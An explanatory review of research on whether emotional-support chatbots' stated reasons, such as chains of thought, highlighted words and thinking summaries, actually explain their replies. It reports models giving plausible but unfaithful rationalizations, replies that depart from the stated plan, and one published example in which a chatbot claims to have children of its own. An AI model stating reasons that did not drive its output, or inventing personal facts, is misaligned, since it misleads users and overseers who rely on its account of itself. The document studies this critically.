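# Do an emotional chatbot's stated reasons explain its replies?

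## What an emotional chatbot decides and what counts as its reason

An emotional chatbot infers a user's emotional state and chooses a reply meant to respond to it. Some, such as Woebot and Wysa, are built for mental health, and people also take their troubles to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *A review of the explainability and safety of conversational agents*, Sarkar, Gaur and colleagues (2023) wrote that one of the main gaps in mental-health chatbots is that they cannot explain their decisions to patients and professionals.

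A current language model will give a reason for its reply whenever someone asks, and the reason will usually sound sensible. A rationale is any reason a model states for its output, from a few words picked out of the user's message to a paragraph of free text. The model produces the rationale as it produces everything else, by predicting likely text, so it can give a plausible reason for comforting a grieving person whatever process inside the system produced the reply.

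In an invented example, a user writes that their dog died this morning and their boss still wants a report by five. The chatbot replies that it is very sorry and that having to work through a day like this sounds awful, but it gives no advice. It then states its reason: "I acknowledged your grief and held back advice because you have just lost your dog."

### The decisions in one reply

Even this short reply depends on an interpretation of what the user feels, what caused the feeling and how the user sees the event, and then on a choice of how to support the user and what words to use.

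Much of the field's vocabulary for these choices comes from *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's formulation, a user arrives with an underlying problem and a negative emotion, whose intensity is rated from 1 to 5. The supporter knows none of this at the start, and support works if the intensity has fallen by the end. The paper's dataset, ESConv, contains 1,053 conversations between crowdworkers, in which each help-seeker picked one of seven emotions: anxiety, depression, sadness, anger, fear, disgust or shame. The message about the dog fits at least three of these, since the user may be sad about the dog, angry with the boss and anxious about five o'clock.

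The cause of the emotion is also unclear. The death is the obvious candidate, but the word "still" suggests that the boss's demand is part of what hurts. The message doesn't settle the user's appraisal either. Appraisal is psychologists' term for how a person evaluates an event, including who they think caused it and whether they think anyone can control it. One user might think the boss callous, while another might blame themselves for not going to the vet last week. They could send identical messages, but the first would probably feel anger and the second guilt. Appraisal also affects whether advice makes sense, since nobody can undo the death but somebody might move the deadline.

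A support strategy is the type of supportive move a reply makes. Liu and colleagues used eight labels: question, restatement or paraphrasing, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, providing suggestions, information, and "others". The reply in the case reflects feelings. The main alternative is a suggestion, such as asking the boss for another day. Liu and colleagues warned that advice such as "You could go for a walk to relax" may offend or even harm if the supporter hasn't explored the problem first. They also thought that comfort without any push towards action may fail to improve how the person feels. So with a deadline hours away, holding back advice has a drawback and needs its own reason. The chatbot's stated reason uses a single "because" to explain both the acknowledgement and the missing advice, but it may be true of only one of them.

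Real replies often mix support strategies, but nearly all research systems allow only one per turn, according to *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026).

It is a further question whether a given model makes these decisions separately. Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of model that differ on exactly this. The plain version learns only the probability of a reply *y* given the conversation *x*, written P(*y* | *x*). The other version generates a strategy label *s* and then a reply that depends on it:

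P(*s*, *y* | *x*) = P(*s* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *s*)

In the labelled version, the strategy is a definite step in the computation, so an experimenter can replace the label and see what happens to the reply. Liu and colleagues did something similar by comparing the model with a copy that drew its strategies at random. Over 100 conversations, people preferred the original overall in 56 and the random copy in 36, which is decent evidence that the label affects the reply. In the plain version, "reflection of feelings" is only an observer's description of the finished text. The same is true of a general-purpose chatbot with no built-in label, so its statement that it chose to reflect the user's feelings may not describe any distinct choice.

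### Cited words, reasoning and displayed thinking

Rationales differ in when the model produces them and in what the reply can draw on, and this limits what each could have done.

Cited words are the parts of the user's message that a system identifies as the reasons for its reply, such as "dog" and "died". These words were in the input, so they could have influenced the reply. Some systems mark the words first and use the marks while writing the reply. Others add the highlights after the reply is written, too late to affect it. In either case, the highlighted words may not be the ones that influenced the reply.

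A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. In this case, the model might write that the user lost a pet today, that talking about the deadline would feel cold, and that it should therefore reflect the grief. The model then computes every word of the reply from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can shape the reply, but the model might have written the same condolence without it.

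A post-hoc explanation is generated after the answer, so it cannot have influenced that answer. This is true even if the app displays "why I said this" above the reply. The explanation may still be accurate, just as a person can explain afterwards why they kept quiet. It can also affect later replies, because the model rereads the conversation on the next turn and may stick to the policy it has just stated. Much of what people ask for as explainability is post-hoc. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, define "user-level explainability" as explanations that a system gives on request once it has made its decision.

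The "thinking" text in a chat window is often a summary of the model's chain of thought rather than the chain of thought itself. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, Claude models reason before they answer and draw on that reasoning in the answer. But developers can retrieve only a summary of the reasoning, whatever settings they use. A different model writes the summary, and the thinking model never receives it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with the raw reasoning hidden and a summary available as an option. In its example, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary mentions the history, art and culture of Paris and the idea of adding a hint of that charm, but the reply is a single sentence naming Paris. A reader of the summary cannot tell whether those thoughts affected the reply.

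Such a summary cannot have influenced the reply, though the reasoning it summarizes could have. Trusting it as an explanation of the reply means assuming that it represents the hidden reasoning fairly and that this reasoning affected the reply. Researchers can avoid the first assumption by using models that return their raw reasoning, as OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models can, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. An interface can also display thinking that was not derived from the hidden reasoning at all. *Watching AI Think* (2026) varied the displayed thinking between groups but used the same prompting to produce everyone's final replies.

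### Four standards for a reason

People who call a rationale "good" may have any of four things in mind.

A rationale is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people or matches the reasons they would give. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping faithfulness and plausibility separate, since a system can have either without the other. One of their examples is a component that learns from human-written explanations to generate text about a model's decision. The text will tend to be plausible because the training rewards plausibility, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful.

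Rationale accuracy is whether the rationale is correct about the user and the situation, whatever part it played in the reply, so it is also distinct from faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on models that explain their answers about images, quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the task, whose correctness does not depend on how the model decided. Usefulness is whether the rationale helps someone with tasks such as predicting the model's behavior, spotting an error or deciding how far to trust it.

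Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the case, worried about liability, has set it never to give advice in a first reply. The stated reason is still accurate, since the user did just lose their dog, and still plausible, since most people would think it considerate. But the chatbot would also have withheld advice from a user whose printer had jammed. The reason is therefore unfaithful as an explanation for withholding advice, because the loss played no part in that decision. It may still be faithful as an explanation for acknowledging grief, because without the death there would have been no grief to acknowledge. It is fairly common for a rationale to be half right in this way, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Because any explanation simplifies, they expect none to capture a model's process completely, and they propose asking how faithful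 a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

A rationale can also be faithful but fail another standard. Suppose the chatbot skipped the advice because it misread the user as mainly furious with the boss. A rationale that reported this reading would be faithful but inaccurate, and it would be useful to a developer because it exposes the mistake. The rationale "your message was under twenty words, and I do not advise on short messages" could be faithful and accurate without convincing anyone that the chatbot had behaved sensibly.

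Judging each standard takes different evidence. Accuracy is harder to judge than it sounds because some of the relevant facts are in the user's head. Kim, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes*, paid crowdworkers to mark the words that caused an emotion and kept only the words that all three workers had chosen. Even so, they noted that only the person who supplied the emotion label could identify its true cause. An outside rater can confirm that the dog died, but only the user can say whether the death or the boss matters more to them at this moment.

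Human ratings are suitable for measuring plausibility, which is about people's reactions, but not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if raters already understood how the model reached its output, they would not need the explanation. A rater who reads the chatbot's reason cannot see the developer's rule. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. It considers the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, since one purpose of an explanation can be to persuade.

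How useful a rationale is depends on who uses it. The sentence may help the grieving user simply because it shows some understanding. A developer who relied on it would wrongly expect the chatbot to offer the printer user a suggestion. A rationale can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided.

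### Emotion causes and response intents before free text

Before language models wrote fluent reasons, researchers tried to make empathetic systems interpretable by exposing particular decisions.

One approach was to detect the cause of the emotion. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Empathetic Response Generation by Recognizing Emotion Cause in Conversations*, worked from conversations such as one in which a speaker feels lonely because all her friends live in another country. Their system predicts one of 32 emotions and gives each word *i* of the conversation a gate *g*ᵢ, which is either 0 or 1 or, in a softer version, the estimated probability that the word belongs to the cause. While the system writes, the gates scale its attention, meaning the weight *a*ᵢ that it puts on each word:

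*a*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ exp(*q*·*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *g*ⱼ exp(*q*·*h*ⱼ)

*q* is the current state of the reply, and *h*ᵢ is the system's representation of the word. A gate of zero removes the word from this layer. The cited words therefore feed into the reply by design, unlike a highlight added afterwards. Uncited words can also influence it, because an ordinary attention layer just before the gated one processes every word. The citations are also coarse, because the training labels marked every word of any utterance that contained a cause. By that rule, the whole message about the dog would be marked, including the mention of the boss.

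People rated the soft version's replies 3.24 for empathy, compared with 2.49 for the best of four earlier systems. These ratings don't measure how well the marked words explain the replies.

Kim and colleagues tied the reply more closely to the cited words. A good listener who hears "I got a gift from a friend last vacation!" responds to "gift" and "friend" rather than "vacation". The researchers' method finds such words without word-by-word labels, makes copies of the message with those words replaced, and favours reply words that fit the original better than the copies. In an altered copy of the dog message, the dog might be playing this morning, so the method would favour expressions of sympathy, which fit the original better.

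The other approach was to choose a label for the reply before writing it. *Use of a Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents* (Welivita and Pu, 2023) used 32 emotions and eight response intents, including acknowledging, consoling, sympathizing and suggesting. One module predicts the label for the next reply, and a second module writes a reply conditioned on it. In one version the predictor is a decision tree, which a developer can read in advance to see how the chatbot will tend to respond to, say, an angry opening. The neural predictor was more accurate, but developers could not foresee its choices, and it matched the label of the human listener's actual response only about 12% of the time on one standard dataset. That low figure is weak evidence against faithfulness, because the reply is conditioned on the predicted label whether or not a human listener would have responded the same way.

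The label "consoling" describes what the reply does but gives no reason for it. The decision tree selects that label because listeners in the training data most often consoled after that sequence of emotions. This explanation is faithful, but it would satisfy hardly any user.

A free-text reason can supply the missing connection between the loss and the acknowledgement. It can also mention an appraisal that has no label and explain why the reply leaves something out, such as advice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ESCoT*, found no earlier emotional support system that gave such comprehensive reasoning, and built one that states the emotion, its cause, the appraisal and the reason for the strategy before the reply. A free-text reason is more expressive than a label, but less closely tied to how the system computes the reply. Welivita and Pu's system is designed to feed its label into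 the module that writes the reply, whereas a free-text reason can mention anything, including considerations that the reply never depended on.

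## Chatbots trained to state reasons before they reply

Developers can tie a chatbot's free-text reason more closely to its reply by training the model to write the reason first, so that it could influence the reply. Several research groups have built emotional support systems this way, mostly by fine-tuning open models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the output the developer wants. These systems hold supportive conversations, so their results don't have to be extrapolated from another task. But a large commercial chatbot may use its reasoning differently from a small model that has learned to fill in a fixed template.

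To train such a system, developers need thousands of replies paired with the reasons behind them. The existing datasets contained replies and sometimes strategy labels, but didn't record why supporters answered as they did, so the developers had language models write the reasons.

### How ESCoT learned to give reasons

In Zhang and colleagues' system, ESCoT, the chain starts with the seeker's emotion, followed by its cause (the stimulus), the appraisal, the strategy reason and the response.

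ChatGPT wrote the system's training conversations. The researchers gave it eight situations at a time from a pool of about 1,300 in ESConv, and it generated 2,943 new ones, such as a person in legal trouble who doesn't know how to protect their rights. For each new situation, it wrote a whole dialogue between a seeker and a supporter and labelled the supporter's turns with strategies. The researchers added six strategies to ESConv's eight, including setting homework and asking the seeker to imagine a better outcome.

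ChatGPT wrote the reasons after the dialogues were finished. The researchers selected 1,708 dialogues and had it explain the supporter's last turn in each. The prompt contained the dialogue, the strategy label and a template for the answer: "To ..., the supporter can use" this strategy "to ...". For the message about the dog, ChatGPT would already have the condolence and the label "reflection of feelings", and would only have to complete a sentence about why reflecting feelings was a good idea. It had no opportunity to conclude that the supporter should have done something else.

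People then corrected the chains by clarifying vague emotions, adding specific examples, shortening long-winded appraisals and fixing mismatches between strategy and response. This probably made the chains more accurate about the seeker, but it couldn't make them faithful, because the correctors had no way of knowing why ChatGPT had written the supporter's turn as it did.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on 1,195 of the dialogues and kept the rest for validation and testing. The model learned to write the four reasoning steps and then the response. ChatGPT had written the response first and the steps afterward, so the model learned to write a chain of thought by imitating post-hoc explanations.

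This origin doesn't make the model's reasons unfaithful. There is even an argument that it encourages the model to use them. For a conversation *x*, a chain *c* and a reply *y*, this kind of training minimizes

−log P(*c* | *x*) − log P(*y* | *x*, *c*)

The second term measures how hard it is for the model to predict the reply once it has the chain. ChatGPT could see the reply when it wrote the chain, so the chain contains hints about the reply, and a model that uses those hints will predict it better. How much the model relies on them has to be tested, though. If the conversation already makes the reply easy to predict, the model can learn to write a suitable chain and a suitable reply with little connection between the two.

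Zhang and colleagues evaluated their model's chains by measuring how many words and phrases the chains shared with the corrected ones. A high score means that the model imitates the reference reasons well, but the score would be just as high if the model ignored its own stated reasons when writing its reply.

### What happened when the researchers removed steps

The main evidence that ESCoT's reasoning has an effect comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what gets worse. Zhang and colleagues deleted steps from the training data, trained a separate model on each reduced version, and had people rate the replies from 0 to 2 for coherence, informativeness and empathy. The last column gives the share of replies that matched the strategy in the chain.

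| Steps written before the reply | Coherence | Informativeness | Empathy | Reply matched strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, stimulus, appraisal, strategy reason | 1.65 | 1.51 | 1.71 | 85% |
| Emotion, strategy reason | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.66 | 79% |
| Strategy reason only | 1.44 | 1.19 | 1.40 | 64% |
| None | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.42 | not applicable |

The quality scores come from three annotators who rated 50 randomly selected responses. Their agreement was modest, at 0.27 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is a common problem with ratings of this kind. A difference like 1.65 against 1.63 therefore means very little. The full chain's advantage over no chain is in empathy and, to a lesser extent, informativeness.

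Two annotators judged 100 chains for the strategy column, and a third settled their disagreements. If that means 100 chains per model, the gap between 85% and 79% could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 79% to 64% probably isn't.

The model that wrote only a strategy reason scored lower on coherence than the model that wrote no reasons (1.44 against 1.63), so stating a reason doesn't automatically improve a reply. The model may have done worse because it had to justify a strategy before it had described the person it was meant to help, and then had to continue from a poor justification. If so, the reason did influence the reply, but made it worse. The model might also have learned less from its training examples, and the ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

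The strategy column comes closest to testing faithfulness. If a model gives reasons for asking a question but then offers advice, those reasons can't explain its reply. Something like this happened in about 15% of cases, even with the full chain. A match is weaker evidence, because the model might have written the same reply after announcing a different strategy or none at all.

The model without reasons did better on automatic scores. Its replies shared more words with the reference replies, scoring 17.45 on the simplest overlap measure against 15.59 for the full chain. Zhang and colleagues gave this little weight because resemblance to a single reply is a poor measure of emotional support. This is reasonable, since two equally kind replies may have almost no words in common.

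### Why retraining cannot test a single reply

The ablation compares the average quality of replies from a model trained with full chains and a model trained without the appraisal step. If the first model does better, developers learn that the appraisal step was worth including in the training data.

The step could have helped in at least two ways. A may use the appraisal it has just written when it writes the reply. Alternatively, training A to write appraisals may have changed its weights so that it understands people better in general. In that case, the reply wouldn't depend on the appraisal, and A would write the same good reply even if somebody deleted the appraisal first.

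The comparison can also make it look as if A ignores its appraisals when it uses them. B may learn to extract the same information directly from the conversation, without the appraisal. The two models would then score the same.

Removing steps also reduces how much the model writes and how much text it trains on. In the ESCoT dataset, the four reasoning steps average about 122 words in total, and the response averages about 27. A model trained without the steps therefore misses most of the text that the full model learned from, regardless of its content.

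To test whether a reply depended on its stated reason, an experimenter has to change the reason while keeping the model the same, then compare P_A(*y* | *x*, *c*) with P_A(*y* | *x*, *c*′), where *c*′ is the altered chain. Researchers have edited chains at run time in other settings, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test for ESCoT.

### Reasons worked out from other people's replies

Other systems learned from conversations between people, which are more natural than those ChatGPT generated. Models still wrote the reasons, though, usually after being given the reply they were explaining.

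Before ESCoT, Fu, Inoue and colleagues (2023) had chatbots state reasons before replying, mostly without fine-tuning, in *Reasoning before Responding*. They used COMET, a model that predicts what people want, feel and intend from commonsense knowledge. For each of a few example conversations, COMET predicted the responder's intention and emotional reaction from the reply the responder had given. The prompt gave ChatGPT these examples, and ChatGPT then stated its own intention and reaction to a new message before writing its reply.

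Fu and colleagues evaluated the stated intentions by comparing them with what the COMET model inferred from the actual human reply. The word overlap was about 13 out of 100 with two examples and about 16 with six. These scores measure how closely ChatGPT's stated intention resembles COMET's guess about someone else's intention, but not whether the stated intention guided ChatGPT's reply.

In one comparison on single messages, a classifier rated the reply's emotion as correct 28% of the time when ChatGPT's prompt included the added inferences, and 6% of the time when it had the same kind of examples without them. Both conditions used the same ChatGPT, so retraining can't explain the difference. But the richer prompt also contained COMET's guesses about what the user felt and wanted, and those guesses might have produced the whole improvement, with ChatGPT's stated intention contributing nothing.

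The system in *IntentionESC* (Zhang, Wang and Jin, 2025) also centers on the supporter's intentions. It first describes the seeker's main issue, emotions, needs and relationship with the supporter. It then states the supporter's intention, names a strategy and gives the response. The researchers adapted the 12 intentions, such as giving hope or getting information, from a list developed for therapists.

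The crowdworkers in ESConv had never stated their intentions, so the researchers worked backwards from the strategy label of each human reply. They looked up which intentions could lead to that strategy and had GPT-4 choose and phrase one that suited the conversation. When one supporter asked, "What makes you anxious about walking home late?", GPT-4 wrote that the supporter wanted to find out specific facts about the seeker's anxiety triggers. That may be right, but a crowdworker might also ask a question because they can't think of anything else to say, and the training data never includes reasons of that kind.

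In *CARE*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write a four-step chain of reasoning for each supporter turn in ESConv's training set. The steps covered the seeker's context, the seeker's beliefs about it, the resulting emotion and a support plan. They discarded any chain whose plan differed from the strategy the human supporter had used. Of 12,759 turns, 8,186 yielded a usable chain. Agreement on the strategy is a reasonable filter for quality, but a model can choose the same strategy as a person for different reasons.

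Before it replies, the chatbot in *STRIDE-ED* (Ji, Fan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the situation, names the speaker's emotion, and picks a strategy, with a sentence on how to carry it out. The researchers showed DeepSeek-R1 the human listener's reply and asked it to imagine being that listener, pick a strategy the reply used, and explain the choice in the first person. Three models, including DeepSeek-R1 itself, then scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 on whether it was "reasonable and accurate in supporting the target reply". This selects for plausibility, since a convincing rationalization would score as highly as a true explanation.

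A chatbot that imitates a human listener's reasons can state reasons that are false for a chatbot. In one published example, a speaker is sentimental about her grandchildren starting school. The model chooses self-disclosure because the nostalgia "echoes my own disbelief at how fast kids grow", and it tells her that it has a 10-year-old and a 13-year-old. The reason fits the reply, and a human listener might well have had it, but the reason and the reply are both false because the chatbot has no children.

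### What the rewards measure

ESCoT and IntentionESC use only supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate examples. CARE and STRIDE-ED add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. In principle, the score could reward faithful reasons.

CARE's score is the product of three checks, each worth 0 or 1:

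*r* = *r*_format × *r*_steps × *r*_strategy

The output passes if it has the required layout, contains all four reasoning steps in the right order, and names in its support plan the strategy that the human used. The content of the first three steps doesn't affect the score, and neither does the reply. For example, a chain that described the owner of the dead dog as delighted would still get full marks if it named the right strategy. Training still changes the reply, because the algorithm reinforces the whole output. A reply that ignores a correct plan is therefore reinforced along with the plan.

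STRIDE-ED's score is a little more informative:

*R* = *r*_format × (1 + *r*_emotion + *r*_strategy)

An output with the wrong layout scores 0. One with the right layout scores 1, plus a point for naming the dataset's emotion label and another for naming the annotated strategy. The emotion point rewards correctly identifying what the speaker feels, which is one aspect of rationale accuracy. The dataset had no strategy labels, so DeepSeek-R1 supplied them. The strategy point therefore partly trains the model to match another model's interpretation of what a human was doing.

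Neither reward measures faithfulness. Either team could have added a term for whether the reply carried out the stated plan. That term would not have measured faithfulness either, for the same reason that ESCoT's matching score does not, but it would have penalized the most obvious failures.

### What the later ablations found

Zhu and colleagues measured how often CARE chose the same strategy as the human supporter. The full system matched the supporter 30.29% of the time, compared with 28.64% before reinforcement learning. Removing all four reasoning steps lowered the full system's rate by about four percentage points, to 26.32%. These low rates are not too alarming, since most messages allow more than one sensible strategy.

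Removing any single step, however, lowered accuracy by less than one point. Accuracy was 30.05% without the context step, 30.09% without the seeker's beliefs, 30.12% without the emotion, and 29.60% even without the support plan, the step that settles the strategy. The steps may overlap so much that any three can make up for the missing fourth, since a description of the context usually reveals the emotion. Writing some reasoning before the reply may also help, more or less regardless of what it contains. In either case, it would be hard to justify calling the "beliefs" step in a particular chain the reason for the strategy.

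Three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in psychology compared CARE's replies with those of a model trained on ESConv without the reasoning, and preferred CARE's in 84% of comparisons. Their agreement was 0.68, far higher than in the ESCoT study. However, they did not assess whether CARE's stated reasons explained its replies.

The ablation of STRIDE-ED used automatic scores. Ji and colleagues reported an overlap with the human reply of 24.66 for the full system, 22.44 without the strategy step and 22.55 without any chain. Removing the strategy step alone lowered the overlap about as much as removing the whole chain, which suggests that the other steps did little for the wording of the reply without the strategy step. They mattered more for recognizing emotion, where accuracy fell from 57.57% to 54.14% without the summary of the situation. In ESCoT, adding the full chain had lowered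 the overlap with reference replies, so the effect of reasoning on this measure differs in direction between the two studies.

The IntentionESC results fit least well with the idea that a longer chain of reasons makes a better reply. Zhang, Wang and Jin ranked five versions of the system against one another, with lower ranks being better. On four of seven measures, the version with the full chain ranked worse than the version that went straight to strategy and response. For empathy, the full chain's average rank was 3.29, compared with 2.72 for the shorter version. The full chain did better at helping seekers explore their problems, and somewhat better overall.

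The researchers examined the outputs and found that the model inferred intentions well but struggled to choose strategies and write replies that fitted them. In other words, the replies often didn't follow from the stated intentions. The researchers suspected that the long chains made the later parts harder to learn.

Their remedy was to add training examples that contained only a strategy and a response, with no emotional analysis or intention. The model trained on this mixture ranked better than direct generation on every measure except basic quality, which covers things like fluency and coherence. It isn't clear why the remedy worked. The extra practice may have taught the model to act on its intentions, or it may have made the model better at replying without them. In the second case, the stated intention would have become less relevant to the reply even as the reply improved. The comparison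 can't separate these explanations, and the new version was also trained on more examples. The samples were small, at 20 to 50 cases per measure, and the annotators' agreement on how comforting a conversation was was only 0.07, barely above chance.

### Replies that depart from the stated plan

Zhang, Wang and Jin also checked each link in 100 chains. GPT-4 judged whether the emotional analysis matched the conversation, whether the intention followed from the analysis, and whether the strategy suited the intention. An expert judged whether the reply carried out the strategy, because GPT-4 had proved unreliable at this. The earlier steps scored fairly well, and the reply scored lowest. The researchers attributed the low score to the model's difficulty in applying strategies or to mistakes in the strategy labels in its training data.

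This check is more demanding than those in the other studies, and it locates the weakness at the step that matters most to a user. But it still tests whether each step is consistent with the previous one, not whether it depends on the previous one. A model could pass all the checks by writing steps that each suit the conversation but don't depend on each other.

The chain can also break at an earlier step. In one of IntentionESC's published examples, a seeker complains that her mother keeps asking for money and has given nothing back after receiving about $10,000 towards a house. The chain correctly states that the seeker needs validation and support for her feelings, but the intention it then gives is to find out about the mother's financial situation. The reply offers brief sympathy and asks what the seeker knows about her mother's finances. This question follows from the intention, but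 the intention does not clearly follow from the need. A reader who saw only the analysis of her emotions would have expected a different reply.

STRIDE-ED has similar gaps between plan and reply. In one example, a parent is disappointed that their son, whom they had thought "the next Einstein", has brought home his first B. The model's stated plan is to reframe the grade as proof of challenging coursework, but it replies that a B is still a great grade, that he'll do better next year and that the parent must be proud. The reply doesn't mention the coursework, and "he'll do better next year" suggests that the grade was disappointing. In another example, the plan is to offer a student concrete ways to enjoy a week off, but the reply only tells them to relax and enjoy it. In both cases the broad label fits the reply fairly well but the specific plan does not, so a check on labels alone would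 miss the mismatch.

It is also easy to read reasoning into a reply that doesn't need it. In CARE's case study, an unemployed seeker suspects that people are talking about them and feels like an outcast. CARE replies that somebody would have spoken up if there were a major problem, and that the seeker should try not to worry and focus on finding a job. Zhu and colleagues say this reply challenges a distorted belief, and they present it as a product of the four-step chain. But they criticize the human reference reply printed beside it, which is almost word for word the same, for playing down the seeker's concern. The figure may contain a mix-up. Even so, the commentary attributes a line of reasoning to one reply and not to a nearly identical one, which shows how little a reply's wording reveals about what produced it.

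### Asking for reasons without training

Most people who want a chatbot to reason like a counsellor will write a prompt rather than train a model. In a 2026 study of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), researchers measured how far different prompts moved three open models from their default responses, using 14 cases derived from CBT sessions. CBT works on the links between a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and often involves questioning an unhelpful belief.

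Giving the models definitions of the therapy protocol and asking for a single chain of thought did not change their behaviour. Another method used several chains of thought to choose between validating the user's feelings, asking Socratic questions and offering an alternative perspective. It guided the choice better, but the shift was only about 1.2 to 1.3%, and all three models still favoured validation. Lack of theoretical knowledge does not explain this, since such models score up to 96% on CBT licensing questions.

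The result should make people suspicious of a general-purpose chatbot that explains its replies in the language of CBT. It can justify validation as a therapeutic choice, but it would probably have offered validation without the protocol. However, the result comes from only fourteen cases, and a prompt that defines a protocol differs from a reason for one reply.

*Steering the Compass* (2026) also found that large models gave unsatisfactory results on CBT conversations when prompted without further training. All the models scored higher when the system predicted a therapy strategy and then aligned the reply with it. The strategy therefore helps produce the reply, much as a separate strategy label does, but the reason for choosing it has no such role. A model could explain the same choice in several ways without changing the reply.

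## Ratings of rationale quality and accuracy

A chatbot can explain the same choice in several ways, so researchers need to tell good explanations from bad ones. They usually compare a rationale's wording with a human-written reference, or have people or another language model rate the rationale. Most of this work concerns explanations of what somebody feels. A supportive chatbot must also decide how to reply, and this work provides little evidence on whether "you have just lost your dog" is a good reason to hold back advice.

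### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE are the usual overlap scores. BLEU comes from machine translation and ROUGE from summarization, and ESCoT's developers scored its chains with measures of this kind. For texts of equal length, the common four-word version of BLEU is

BLEU = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *p*ₙ is the share of the rationale's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts.

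Suppose the reference for the message about the dog is "the user is grieving because their dog died this morning". Here are two possible rationales, each ten words long like the reference:

| Rationale | Correct? | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| losing a beloved pet today has left this person heartbroken | Yes | 0.10 | 0 |
| the user is grieving because their boss died this morning | No | 0.90 | 0.66 |

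The correct rationale shares only the word "this" with the reference. The wrong one shares nine of its ten words, seven of its nine two-word sequences, five of its eight three-word sequences and three of its seven four-word sequences. Its score is therefore (9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4), or about 0.66. Neither score gives extra weight to the word that makes the wrong rationale say the boss died.

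Real rationales can produce the same problem. In *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023), two trained linguistics students read posts from a COVID-19 support forum on Reddit. They rated up to 24 appraisals per post, such as how far the writer blamed other people, and wrote a reason for each rating. The two students' reasons for the same appraisal of the same post scored as less alike than reasons taken from different posts, though they ought to be more alike. The scores were 0.042 against 0.060 by BLEU and, with a smaller gap, 0.253 against 0.261 by ROUGE-L. This is probably because reasons about the same kind of appraisal share stock phrases, whatever the post is about.

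BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, ranked the pairs correctly, but their scores were close, at 0.357 and 0.336. Zhan and colleagues decided that none of these measures captured similarity of meaning well enough, so they used human raters.

### What people thought of ChatGPT's reasons

When ChatGPT and its competitors appeared, researchers hoped that emotion recognition systems could finally explain their predictions. *Refashioning Emotion Recognition Modelling* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) listed explanation among the potential benefits of large language models, along with their huge training data and ability to work across domains. Zhan and colleagues also asked for rationales to find out why models made their predictions.

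Crowdworkers judged the rationales on four criteria, and the researchers converted their judgments to scores from 0 to 1. ChatGPT scored higher than the students for factuality (0.84 against 0.73) and usefulness (0.85 against 0.72). They tied at 0.88 for relevance, and the students scored slightly higher for whether the rationale justified the rating (0.95 against 0.93). The smaller open models did worse. One of them, FLAN-T5, sometimes just repeated its rating when asked for a reason, and scored 0.13 for usefulness.

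ChatGPT did well, but the comparison favoured it in some ways. Its rationales were twice as long as the students' and borrowed more wording from the posts, which the researchers thought might explain its higher scores. Also, the crowdworkers only saw cases where ChatGPT and two other models had all given ratings within one point of a student's on a nine-point scale. The study therefore found that ChatGPT could write a good explanation for a nearly correct rating, but the sample didn't include its explanations for mistakes, which users most need to see through.

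The criteria don't measure faithfulness either. For factuality, crowdworkers judged whether the rationale "faithfully reflects" the post, but this is a question about accuracy that they could answer without knowing anything about the model. For justification, they judged whether the rationale explained why the chosen rating was appropriate. Two of the models wrote their rationale in response to a second prompt, after they had given the rating, so the rationale couldn't have affected it. One of these models, Alpaca-7B, still scored 0.82 for justification.

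Zhan and colleagues cited earlier work which found that a model sometimes writes a rationale only to justify its answer. They took this as a reason to check the rationale against the post, but that check cannot show how the model arrived at its rating.

### Scoring explanations against psychologists' criteria

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so newer studies often use a language model instead. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) tested explanations for expert alignment, meaning whether they rely on the kind of evidence that experts in a field consider relevant. In one of their seven tasks, emotion labelling, a model reads a Reddit comment, picks one of 28 labels (27 emotions or "neutral"), and explains its choice in a few sentences. The sample contains 100 comments, spread evenly over the labels.

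The researchers had OpenAI's o3 draft a list of criteria from the academic literature, which psychologists then corrected. The final list has 18, such as "mentions of loss or disappointment cue sadness, disappointment, or grief". A second model, GPT-5-mini, then scores each explanation in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects any claim that the comment doesn't support or that doesn't help explain the label.
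3. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and scores each group 1 (complete alignment), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none).
4. It gives each claim the best score among its groups, and averages over all *n* claims, with rejected claims counting as 0.

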